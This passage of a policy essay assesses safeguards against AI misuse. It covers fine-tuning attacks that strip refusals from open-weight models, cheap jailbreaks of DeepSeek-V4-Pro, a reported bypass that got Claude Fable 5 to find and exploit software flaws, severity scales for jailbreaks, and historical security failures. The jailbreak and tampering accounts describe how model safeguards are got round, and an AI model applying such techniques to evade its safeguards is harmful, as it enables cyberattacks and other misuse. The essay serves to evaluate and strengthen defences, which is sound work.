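*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) goes further than filtering by actively suppressing a subject throughout training. Glarou and Jaggi tested the method on medical knowledge as a harmless substitute. In a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. If the same ratio applied to the $50 attack on Deep Ignorance, the computing would cost about $1,000, which a novice with $5,000 could still afford. The method would be more effective against an adversary who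 is short of data.

Defences also tend to prove weaker when people other than their inventors test them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that papers often report resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while outside testers find that the best methods resist only several hundred. They tried nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. They adjusted each attack to the model and rejected any result that reduced the model's general ability by more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 out of 1 for harmfulness after at least one attack. The study tested refusals rather than missing knowledge, so it doesn't refute filtering, but it leaves little support for a claim that an open-weight model will keep refusing.

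Sometimes an adversary doesn't have to alter the model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request that FAR.AI made directly. But three simple jailbreaks, which took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of effort, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

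At $25 an hour, those times come to about $6 to $63 of labor. Somebody had already published the quickest jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, so the 15 minutes doesn't include the time spent discovering it. FAR.AI ran the tests on DeepSeek's own service, where the company could still block all three jailbreaks. It can't block them on copies that people have downloaded, so the effort needed for the easiest known attack on those copies can fall but not rise.

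### How much time withholding buys

A developer that keeps its weights secure still can't stop others from publishing a comparable model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It bases this on an index of general capability, so the lag in any one field may differ.

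The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so it may not be shrinking steadily.

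If the institute's range applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, an equally capable open-weight model would arrive between August and November 2026. But an average can't predict the date for a particular model. According to The Decoder, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 and found it stronger than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the hacking work.

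In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its day, in stages because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It published a small version in February, then larger ones, and finally the full model in November. By August, two recent graduates had trained a similar model with about $50,000 of computing and published it. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have been unnecessary, but it gave the company nine months to look for misuse before publishing the full model, which it could not undo.

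A delay helps only if somebody uses it to prepare. In cybersecurity, defenders with early access to a strong model can find and repair flaws before attackers get one as capable. The Decoder reports the institute's warning that cheap open models leave defenders less time to prepare. A four-month delay would help less against a biological weapon, because nobody can develop vaccines and build stockpiles that quickly. A claim that depends on withholding a model should therefore have an expiry date, and the developer should move that date forward if a comparable open-weight model appears.

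### The cost to legitimate users

Almost everyone subject to an access limit is harmless, so even a small error rate affects many people. Suppose a service has 50 million users, of whom 500 are dangerous. If its system bans 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly bans 0.1% of the others, it bans 450 dangerous users and about 50,000 harmless ones. Human review and appeals can reduce the number of wrongful bans, but they cost money and give dangerous users a chance to persuade a reviewer to restore their access.

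Identity checks take away users' privacy and shut out people without the right documents. Limits based on nationality, such as the US government's order on Claude Fable 5, exclude people regardless of their intentions. Programmes that vet users tend to favour organisations the developer already knows. A large bank can get early access to a model that finds software flaws, while a small hospital, or a volunteer who maintains widely used software, may have to wait. If attackers get an equivalent model a few months later, those defenders will be the least prepared, so excluding them also reduces safety.

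Developers can reduce these drawbacks by limiting only the functions that do the most damage and have the fewest legitimate users. OpenAI does roughly this with Astra. This approach suits advanced hacking better than biology, where students and doctors ask many of the same questions as a novice would.

Withholding the weights has a different drawback, because outsiders can't study or adapt the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Releasing weights also helps research on safeguards. Rosati and colleagues could challenge the Deep Ignorance result because O'Brien and colleagues had published their models.

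## Respond when a safeguard is bypassed after release

Clymer and colleagues point out that many more people can search for weaknesses in a model's safeguards once it is released to the public, so a claim that was true at launch can become false a month later.

To see how much the number of searchers matters, suppose that each skilled person who tries has a 1 in 2,000 chance per month of finding a universal jailbreak. A red team of 50 would have about a 2.5% chance of finding one in a month. If 5,000 people start searching after the release, the chance is

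1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.92.

These numbers are invented, and real searchers often try the same ideas, which lowers the chance of a bypass. But according to Davies, the UK institute's team has broken the safeguards of every frontier model it tested, so a developer should expect a bypass at some point and include in its claim how quickly it will respond.

### Three policies and a simulated failure

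In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a hypothetical developer releases a model only if the estimated risk is below its threshold. After release, its red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, for months if necessary, including ones that others have posted or are selling. If the developer predicts from the results that risk will exceed the threshold, it must correct the deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model.

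Clymer and colleagues admit that one month is an arbitrary choice. To check whether it is short enough, they use their uplift model to simulate a sudden failure. In each run, novices begin their attempts at random times, and the safeguards work until a chosen date, when a universal jailbreak makes them useless. Averaged over many runs, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. A developer that needs one month to respond would therefore act before the risk crossed the threshold, even if it could find no fix and had to restrict access.

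How much time the developer has to spare depends on when the month begins. In the safety case, it begins when the developer identifies the problem, although according to a footnote the month also includes the time needed to notice the problem. If the month begins at identification, the developer has at most two months to notice the jailbreak. That is probably enough for a jailbreak that a hobbyist posts online, but may not be enough for one that a criminal sells to five buyers.

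The simulation assumes that a jailbroken model is as helpful as a model with no safeguards, which is a cautious assumption. It also assumes that a novice's rate of progress depends only on how likely he already is to succeed and on which model he can use, so someone halfway through a project speeds up when the jailbreak appears. Finally, it assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt, or when. This seems optimistic, because news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise not have tried.

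The three-month delay also depends on how novices make progress. If they are very unlikely to succeed until they have done months of work, a jailbreak raises the risk slowly. The hypothetical novices in the earlier example of expected harm gain the same amount from every month of work, so there would be no delay. With a safeguard that doubles the time for every request, they cause 48 units of harm a year. On the day a universal jailbreak appeared, the rate would rise to 96, above the limit of 54.

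A developer in that position could still set a budget for failures if its limit applied to the whole year. Each month without working safeguards would add

(96 − 48) / 12 = 4 units

of harm. The developer has 6 units to spare, so its safeguards can be out of action for a total of six weeks a year. It could afford one failure that took a month to fix, but not two. Response time is therefore only half of what a developer needs to estimate, and the other half is how often the safeguards will fail.

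### When a month is too long

Clymer and colleagues state that a one-month response is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes three days with a jailbroken model. One attacker could carry out ten such attacks within the month. A developer that responded in 24 hours would stop nearly all of them.

Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open problem. A developer can't solve it by promising to patch faster, because somebody first has to notice the bypass. The developer has to rely more on filters that work before the user sees an answer, and on limits to how much one account can do in a day. Its claim may also have to depend on defences outside its control. Clymer and colleagues mention using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure, which reduces the harm from misuse however long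 the developer takes to respond.

### The Claude Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to restrict a model over a reported bypass three days after its release. The company had released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

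Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes what the company had claimed at the model's launch. The US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, and thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and to catch successful attacks through monitoring.

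Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), public reports say that a US company took its researchers' concerns to senior officials. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users that day.

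On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter.

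### What officials and Anthropic each held

The main government document is Lutnick's letter of 12 June, which two news agencies saw. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times) reports that Lutnick cited export laws but gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic also complained that the letter had no specific details. A Commerce spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg, so the public has the government's technical case only secondhand.

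Mondaq relays reports of a serious bypass that unlocked the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working code to exploit them. Officials also objected to the company's behavior. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported a senior official's view that Anthropic's reaction to the concerns had led to the order and damaged the government's trust.

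There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly on incomplete evidence. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and only safeguards kept the public from getting the same ability through Fable 5. Someone found a way around those safeguards within three days, and officials could not know how far the bypass went. If they cut off access to a model, they could restore it later, but they could not undo an attack.

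Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. On 12 June, it said that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that regulators would halt almost all new releases by every leading developer if they recalled models over findings like this.

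After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic published its test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had tried the task on weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and many of them found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

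More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Export control experts told Reuters that the department might lack the authority for its order, because customers use AI models remotely and the regulations do not cover remote access. A person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before release. Both accounts call for caution because the two sides were already in conflict. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

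The published evidence about what Amazon's researchers demonstrated favours Anthropic, but almost all of it comes from Anthropic, and some of it fits the company's description poorly. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case involving only routine defensive work. But the list it published in July of what Fable 5's filters should stop included the automatic generation of exploits. The model had written code of a kind that the filters were supposed to catch, though a demonstration may be far from a usable weapon.

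The tests also do not show the limits of the technique. Weaker models matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in the report, but their task may have been easier if the testers already knew where to look. Officials would have had more reason to worry if the technique could also get Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model could. Anthropic says it exposed no such ability. An independent team could check by using the technique on software whose flaws the weaker models had failed to find, but neither side has published such a test.

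How the dispute ended doesn't settle it either. Officials may have lifted the order because the new filter removed a real danger, or because they concluded that the danger had been small. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, it weakens the case for the suspension, but it would be more convincing coming from the researchers themselves.

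### What the new filter cost

Anthropic's filters already blocked many harmless requests because the company built in a "safety margin", stopping requests that are probably innocent in order to miss fewer harmful ones. The margin for Fable 5 was wider than for any of the company's earlier models, and many users had complained about it. The new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

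Anthropic did not say how many more. If the new filter wrongly flagged one extra request in 200, a programmer who made 100 requests a day would be interrupted one extra time every other day. The programmer would still get an answer, but from a weaker model, because Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Some of these users are trying to make software safer, so a wider margin can slow defenders as well as attackers, even though Anthropic counts debugging and fixing simple flaws as benign work that its filters are not meant to block.

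The filter's benefit is also hard to judge. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities that the report describes Fable 5 finding. Requests that use the technique now go to a model that may be able to do the same work. If the company was right that the bypass was harmless, the filter added little safety and somewhat inconvenienced programmers. The filter is worth more if the technique could have given users access to abilities that only Fable 5 has, as officials feared.

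The 99% figure applies only to one technique in its reported form, and variations may succeed more or less often. At a 1% failure rate, if tries were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within 69 tries. Anthropic says that what occasionally gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Hurried patches tend to be broad, because a developer can more easily show that a patch stops an attack than that it leaves legitimate requests alone. If each bypass leads to broader blocking that nobody later narrows, the model becomes steadily less useful, and some users will move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted the tighter safeguards as a remaining concern, along with uncertainty about how anyone would assess the next jailbreak. Anthropic has promised to refine the filter. A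 developer could make such a promise testable by publishing the rate of wrongly blocked requests before and after the patch, and a date by which it intends to bring the rate back down.

When a developer widens the margin by blocking more harmless behaviour, there are more harmless bypasses to find. Readers therefore learn little about the danger from a report that someone has "jailbroken" a model unless it specifies what the jailbreak unlocked.

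### Two scales for rating a bypass

In June neither side could point to an agreed standard for how serious a bypass has to be before a government should act. In July Anthropic published a draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. In November the Frontier Model Forum published its version 1.0, which is very similar to Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware suggests that Anthropic may have contributed to it, but has no confirmation.

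| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible ratings | CJS-0 to CJS-4, each level several times as serious as the one below | Low to critical |
| Capability gain | Scored up to 4, for expert-level output or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences | 0 for no gain over existing tools; 3 for about the same ability as the model without safeguards |
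| Scope | 0 if the technique works on a single vulnerability | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Counts the effort and skill needed once the attacker has the technique | 0 if an expert has to steer the model; 3 if a novice can run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted person keeps it secret; full score if public | 0 if it takes heavy spending, special access or special equipment; 3 if anyone can look it up |
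| If the gain is zero | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | The gain limits the final rating, whatever the other scores |

Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so they would not help in a dispute about biology. The forum groups its first two factors as severity and the other two as likelihood. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the forum will test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks, so the details may change.

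The scales differ in how much room they leave for judgement. Under Anthropic's draft, assessors may raise the rating above the total score but may not lower it, which guards against a company understating its own failure. They might raise it because a narrow jailbreak revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software, or because the developer has no quick fix. In the forum's version, capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rating, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find and use.

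The forum's definition of capability gain may have a flaw. It defines a score of zero by comparison with other people's tools, and a score of three by comparison with the developer's own model without safeguards. If a weak model is no better at hacking than free software, a jailbreak that removed all its safeguards would fit both definitions. The forum presumably intends a score of zero in that case. The problem does not arise with a model as capable as Fable 5.

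### Scoring the Fable 5 bypass

The table below scores the bypass on the forum's four factors, first by Anthropic's account and then by the concerns raised with officials, as Mondaq relays them from public reports. The scores are only illustrative, since neither side has published any and the forum had not yet written its scale in June. Both columns have the same scores for ease of use and discovery because the public argument was about what the bypass unlocked.

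| Factor | Anthropic's account | The account behind the order |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models find the same flaws | 3: access to the model's unrestricted cyber ability |
| Scope | 1: several flaws, one demonstration of an exploit | 2: unknown flaws in other software, and working exploits |
| Ease of use | 2: a request to read code and fix it | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 1: specialist researchers found it | 1 |
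| Sum | 4, but zero gain keeps the rating at the bottom | 8 out of 12 |

Capability gain accounts for three of the four points between the totals, and it also determines whether the other scores count. On Anthropic's draft scale, the first column would rate CJS-0, and scoring would stop before anyone considered scope. By contrast, if the true score for ease of discovery were 2 instead of 1, both totals would rise by a point and the gap between them would stay the same.

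In June, a scale would have been most useful for directing both sides to a question they could test, which is what an attacker could do with the bypass but not with other tools. Anthropic ran part of that test within about two weeks. If a scale had already been in place, the government's testers could have run it too, with the same software and comparison models, and the two sides could have argued about the results. The testers would still have needed the full report from Amazon's researchers, because a summary over the phone is not enough to score a bypass.

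### Should a bypass that adds nothing rate zero?

The rule that a jailbreak rates zero if it doesn't help an attacker is appealing because a developer's security team has limited time, and an attacker gains nothing from tricking a model into doing what a free scanner does. Anthropic's draft illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software. The draft assumes that no other tool could discover Log4Shell in December 2021, so a jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate zero.

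The rule can go wrong when the other tools are also jailbroken models. Suppose two companies' models, once their safeguards are bypassed, are the only tools that can help with an attack. Attackers would do $10 million of damage a year if they could use at least one of the models and $2 million if they could use neither. Each company rates its own bypass at zero because attackers could use the other company's model instead. Each is right that fixing only its own model would prevent no damage, but fixing both would prevent $8 million of damage a year.

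Assessors can avoid this by comparing a jailbreak only with tools that would remain if every developer fixed what it could. That comparison would include published hacking software and open-weight models, but not a competitor's jailbroken model. Anthropic's case over Fable 5 partly holds under this stricter test. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would be excluded because they run on their developers' servers, where the developers could block the behaviour. But Kimi K2.7 belongs to a family of open-weight models and could produce the same results, so a score of zero looks right for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

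It is less clear that the technique itself deserved a zero. A researcher who stops after a harmless demonstration has shown that the safeguards can be bypassed, but not how much harm the bypass could allow. An assessor who scores only the demonstration may give a zero to a method that could do much more. Before giving a zero, the developer could ask specialists to spend a fixed time, such as 40 hours, trying to produce something more dangerous with the same method, and then score the worst result. A zero means that developers can handle the jailbreak through ordinary policies and security ratings. The forum itself warns that such a jailbreak may still be harmful and that developers should not ignore it.

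Existing tools may also be slower or more expensive than the model. The Chinese espionage group that used Claude Code could do its own hacking, but the model saved it much labour. Anthropic's draft counts a large saving of experts' time as a gain. Under the forum's scale, a jailbreak for flooding a website with traffic adds nothing if criminals already sell that service, but it can score higher if it produces a better attack than those on sale. An assessor would have to decide whether an attack that is a hundred times cheaper counts as better. It should, because cheaper attacks are more numerous.

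The comparison also changes as freely available tools improve, so a jailbreak's rating falls without anybody fixing it. A lower rating is a sensible reason to repair other jailbreaks first, but it does not mean that the public is safer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead uses a fixed comparison for new chemical and biological weapons, to a world that has only the AI models of 2023. A developer could report both, using the moving comparison to set priorities and the fixed one to show whether the total danger is growing.

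### Tie each rating to a deadline

Neither scale determines when a developer should withdraw a model, or when a government may order it to. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the reporting channels around the clock. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, and much of the harm may have happened by the time Anthropic responds.

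A developer can go further by publishing a deadline for each rating before release. It might promise to block a critical bypass within four hours of confirming it, and to switch off the affected functions if it can't. The deadline should depend on how quickly an attacker could do serious harm, not on how long engineers expect a fix to take. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release, as in a fire drill. A drill would show whether four hours is realistic.

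Deadlines don't help with a bypass the developer never hears about. Most people who find a jailbreak lack the standing that Amazon's researchers had to get officials' attention, and AI Frontiers argues that outside researchers need better ways to report what they find. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it restored the model. It also keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days, which lets it search for earlier uses of a technique it has just learned about. If a bypass stays secret for longer, some of the evidence will be gone.

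Officials' complaint about Anthropic's reaction suggests that a good severity score would not have satisfied them. The company has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. This could prevent a repeat of June, when officials and the company argued over a report they had not yet examined together.

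The developer also needs a way to restrict part of a service. Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to switch off only Fable 5's work on software vulnerabilities, it could have offered the government that restriction while they examined the report, and people who used the model to write letters or study chemistry might have kept their access.

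## Compare the claim with past assessments that proved wrong

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Experts who defended earlier security systems were often more confident, and some were wrong by enormous factors. AI developers could easily repeat most of their mistakes. The five cases below all ended in failure, so they show how security claims go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

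### Enigma

In the Second World War, the German armed forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a portable machine that replaced each letter typed into it with another. When its makers sold it in the 1920s, they advertised more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter, according to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*. *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma* (Miller, 2019) attributes Germany's misplaced confidence in the machine partly to the huge number of possible settings.

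The number of settings did not matter because the Allies did not try them one by one. Polish mathematicians worked out the machine's internal wiring in the 1930s from intercepted messages and a few documents sold by a spy. They then built machines to speed up the rest of the search. The British took over their methods and also exploited German habits, such as sending the same message word for word on two networks with different keys.

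The Germans had good evidence of this early on. Meyer, in *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), tells how they found decrypted German messages among captured Polish papers in 1939. Their specialists re-examined the machine and found a real weakness in the way operators told each other the setting for a message. But they doubted that the Poles had exploited it, because that would have taken a special machine or a very long job on punched-card equipment. The Poles had in fact built a special machine. The Germans corrected the weakness in 1940 and, as a precaution, had operators connect ten pairs of letters on the machine's plugboard instead of six. The number of ways to connect *n* pairs is

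26! / ((26 − 2*n*)! × *n*! × 2ⁿ),

so the change multiplied the possibilities by about 1,500. In the same year the British began to read the main key of the German air force, and they read it almost without a break until the war ended.

The navy's reviews went no better. In September 1941 Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, noticed that convoys were eluding his patrols and asked the naval staff whether the enemy had the code. According to the Naval Submarine League, the staff told him that penetration of the cipher "does not come into question", although it also began a full investigation. The British were by then decoding his submarines' messages about 41 hours after transmission. A bibliography from the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies at Exeter summarises the navy's October review as "no problems". In August 1943 an agent in Washington reported that the Allies were reading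 the submarines' orders. The navy left the question open and preferred to blame radar and treason.

Captured Polish officers also told the Germans that Enigma messages had been readable before the war. They could not explain the method, because they had been too senior to do the work themselves, and the Germans concluded that any success was in the past. An AI developer is in a similar position when it hears a credible report of a jailbreak from someone who can't or won't share the prompt.

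Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, found that some of Germany's best mathematicians worked on codes. But the army never let its codebreakers see real German traffic, so they could not test the ciphers as operators used them. When they warned in 1942 that all the army's hand ciphers were solvable, the communications staff answered that Germany had won all her battles using those ciphers. In July 1944 the navy finally told Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein to investigate the security of its Enigma. He started with no knowledge of the machine and found a way to break it within six months.

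Meyer reports that by 1944 the Germans were behaving as if they suspected the Allies were reading Enigma, and they forbade users to send secret information by it. Yet they never lost confidence in the cipher teleprinter that carried some of their most important messages, which the Allies were also reading. They had a better Enigma rotor ready for production in February 1943 but put off the decision because they still considered the machine secure. American investigators concluded after the war that any one of several modest improvements could have stopped the Allies from breaking Enigma. The reviews that judged Enigma secure did so much damage because they delayed improvements that Germany could have made.

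### RSA-129

The security of the RSA cipher depends on how hard it is to factor a large number, that is, to find the primes that multiply to make it. In August 1977, RSA's inventors published a message in *Scientific American*, enciphered with a 129-digit number, and offered $100 to the first person to read it. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, had written to the magazine's columnist, Martin Gardner, that factoring a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, describes how they factored the 129-digit number in April 1994.

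Rivest assumed in his estimate that the attacker would use the best known method and that the attacker's computer would take a billionth of a second to multiply two 125-digit numbers and reduce the result to its remainder. Gardner's headline said only that the cipher "would take millions of years to break".

Rivest's estimate proved wrong mainly because methods of attack improved, although people often blame a failure to foresee faster computers. He had imagined a machine that was still barely feasible in 1994. At a billion multiplications a second, it would have done about 1.3 × 10³³ multiplications in his estimated 40 quadrillion years. Atkins and colleagues estimated that a newer method would have had a fair chance of success after 5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, which the same machine could do in two months. Better methods had therefore made the attack about 240 quadrillion times faster on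 the same machine. If computers had doubled in speed every 18 months for those 17 years, they would have become only about 2,600 times faster.

Part of the 240 quadrillion may come from a mistake. The fastest method with a published analysis in 1977 needed at most 1.3 × 10³² multiplications, a tenth of Rivest's apparent figure, so he may have miscounted the zeros. He could not remember how he had done the calculation. Such an error would hardly matter next to the rest, but it is a little worrying that such a famous number went unchecked for so long.

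The team used another method, which suited ordinary workstations. About 600 volunteers ran it on more than 1,600 machines, mostly at night and on weekends. With some help from larger computers, they finished the main stage in under 220 days. An estimate of the attack's price would have been wrong here too, because strangers on the internet donated most of the computing. In 2015 someone factored the same number in about a day on rented computers for about $30.

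Four months into the work, Atkins and colleagues had forecast that they would need more than 13 million pieces of data, but they ended up needing 8.2 million. They gave rough figures for 512-bit keys, which were then in common use, but advised against any firm prediction. They expected that a serious attempt would use a newer method than theirs, and another team factored a 512-bit number that way in 1999.

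Rivest's letter also set an expiry date for the $100 offer, 1 April 1982. Gardner's column left out the date, and by 1994, when the message was read, nobody involved remembered it. The inventors would have been right if they had claimed only that nobody would read the message before the offer expired.

### DES

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed with advice from the NSA. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. Diffie and Hellman (1977), in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*, priced the crudest attack, which is to try them all. They imagined a machine with a million chips, each of which tested a million keys a second. It would take

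2⁵⁶ / 10¹² ≈ 72,000 seconds

to try every key, or 20 hours. They thought the machine would cost about $20 million.

The government disputed the estimate and kept the standard. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that IBM considered the key more than adequate for its intended commercial uses. The two sides were partly talking about different adversaries. An intelligence agency could afford $20 million, but a thief who wanted to read bank transfers could not. Diffie later raised the estimate to $50 million for a two-day search. So for the first few years, the key may well have been secure against thieves but not against intelligence agencies.

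The US standards agency kept renewing DES in 1983, 1988 and 1993 as chips became cheaper. In 1996 seven cryptographers and engineers, including Diffie, Rivest and Matt Blaze, who later wrote about safes, published *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*. They estimated how long a DES key would last against attackers with different budgets. The ranges in their estimates reflect two kinds of chip.

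| Attacker | Budget | Time to find a DES key |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $400 | 38 years |
| Small business | $10,000 | 18 months |
| Department of a company | $300,000 | 3 hours to 19 days |
| Large company | $10 million | 6 minutes to 13 hours |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds |

Anyone who asked whether DES was secure in 1996 could therefore have received a truthful answer anywhere between 12 seconds and 38 years.

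Officials still spoke as if an attacker would use ordinary computers. In 1998 a Justice Department official, Robert Litt, told senators that breaking one DES message had taken 14,000 personal computers more than four months, and that the police did not have such resources. In July of that year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a special-purpose machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. The group was somewhat lucky, since a full search would have taken about nine days, but a charity could now afford an attack that the government had once treated as possible only for rich states. The mathematics of the attack had not changed since 1977, but the government had not updated its assessment as more people became able to pay for it.

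### Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores much of the US government's highly enriched uranium. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences before dawn and reached the outer wall of the storage building. They painted slogans on the wall and hammered at it before a guard confronted them.

The Energy Department's inspector general investigated and published *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12 National Security Complex* that August. The site was supposed to have several layers of protection, including fences, sensors, cameras and armed guards, but a camera that should have shown the activists had been out of order for about six months. Staff had become used to frequent false alarms. A guard inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The inspectors also found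 that the site had relied on temporary substitutes for broken equipment, and that federal managers believed they should not interfere with how the contractor ran its security.

The safeguards at Y-12 failed because they had decayed, not because anyone had outwitted their design. Suppose five independent layers each stop an intruder 90% of the time. An intruder would get past all five once in 100,000 attempts. If poor maintenance lowered each layer's rate to 50%, an intruder would get past all five once in 32 attempts. The layers at Y-12 were not even independent, because the same contractor and the same habits affected most of them.

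AI safeguards don't deteriorate physically, but developers change them constantly, and a setting can be wrong for weeks without visible damage. In one small example, OpenAI sent the UK institute a version of GPT-5.5's safeguards with the wrong configuration. False alarms are also a danger. When a developer widens its filters after a bypass, its reviewers have to read more reports about harmless users, and, like the guard who heard hammering, they may start to assume that the next report is a false alarm too.

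### Machine-learning defences

Since about 2013 researchers have known that small changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a classifier mislabel it. They have published many defences, usually with tests in which the defence did well. Other researchers have then attacked those defences with methods adapted to each one.

| Later test | Defences tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* | 9 from one conference | 6 failed completely and 1 partly |
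| Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* | 13 | All 13 failed |
| Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), *The Attacker Moves Second* | 12 for language models | All 12 failed, most of them to over 90% of attacks |

In total, 32 of 34 defences failed at least partly. The 2025 results are the most relevant to AI misuse because those defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of their inventors had reported that almost no attack succeeded.

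The 2020 results are in some ways more discouraging. By then, researchers in the field knew that a defence needs testing against attacks adapted to it, and the inventors of the 13 defences had tried to do that, but not hard enough. An inventor who has spent a year on a defence has little desire to spend another year trying to break it, and may stop when the first few attacks fail. A developer that reports an "adaptive" red team should therefore say how many different approaches the team tried after its first one failed.

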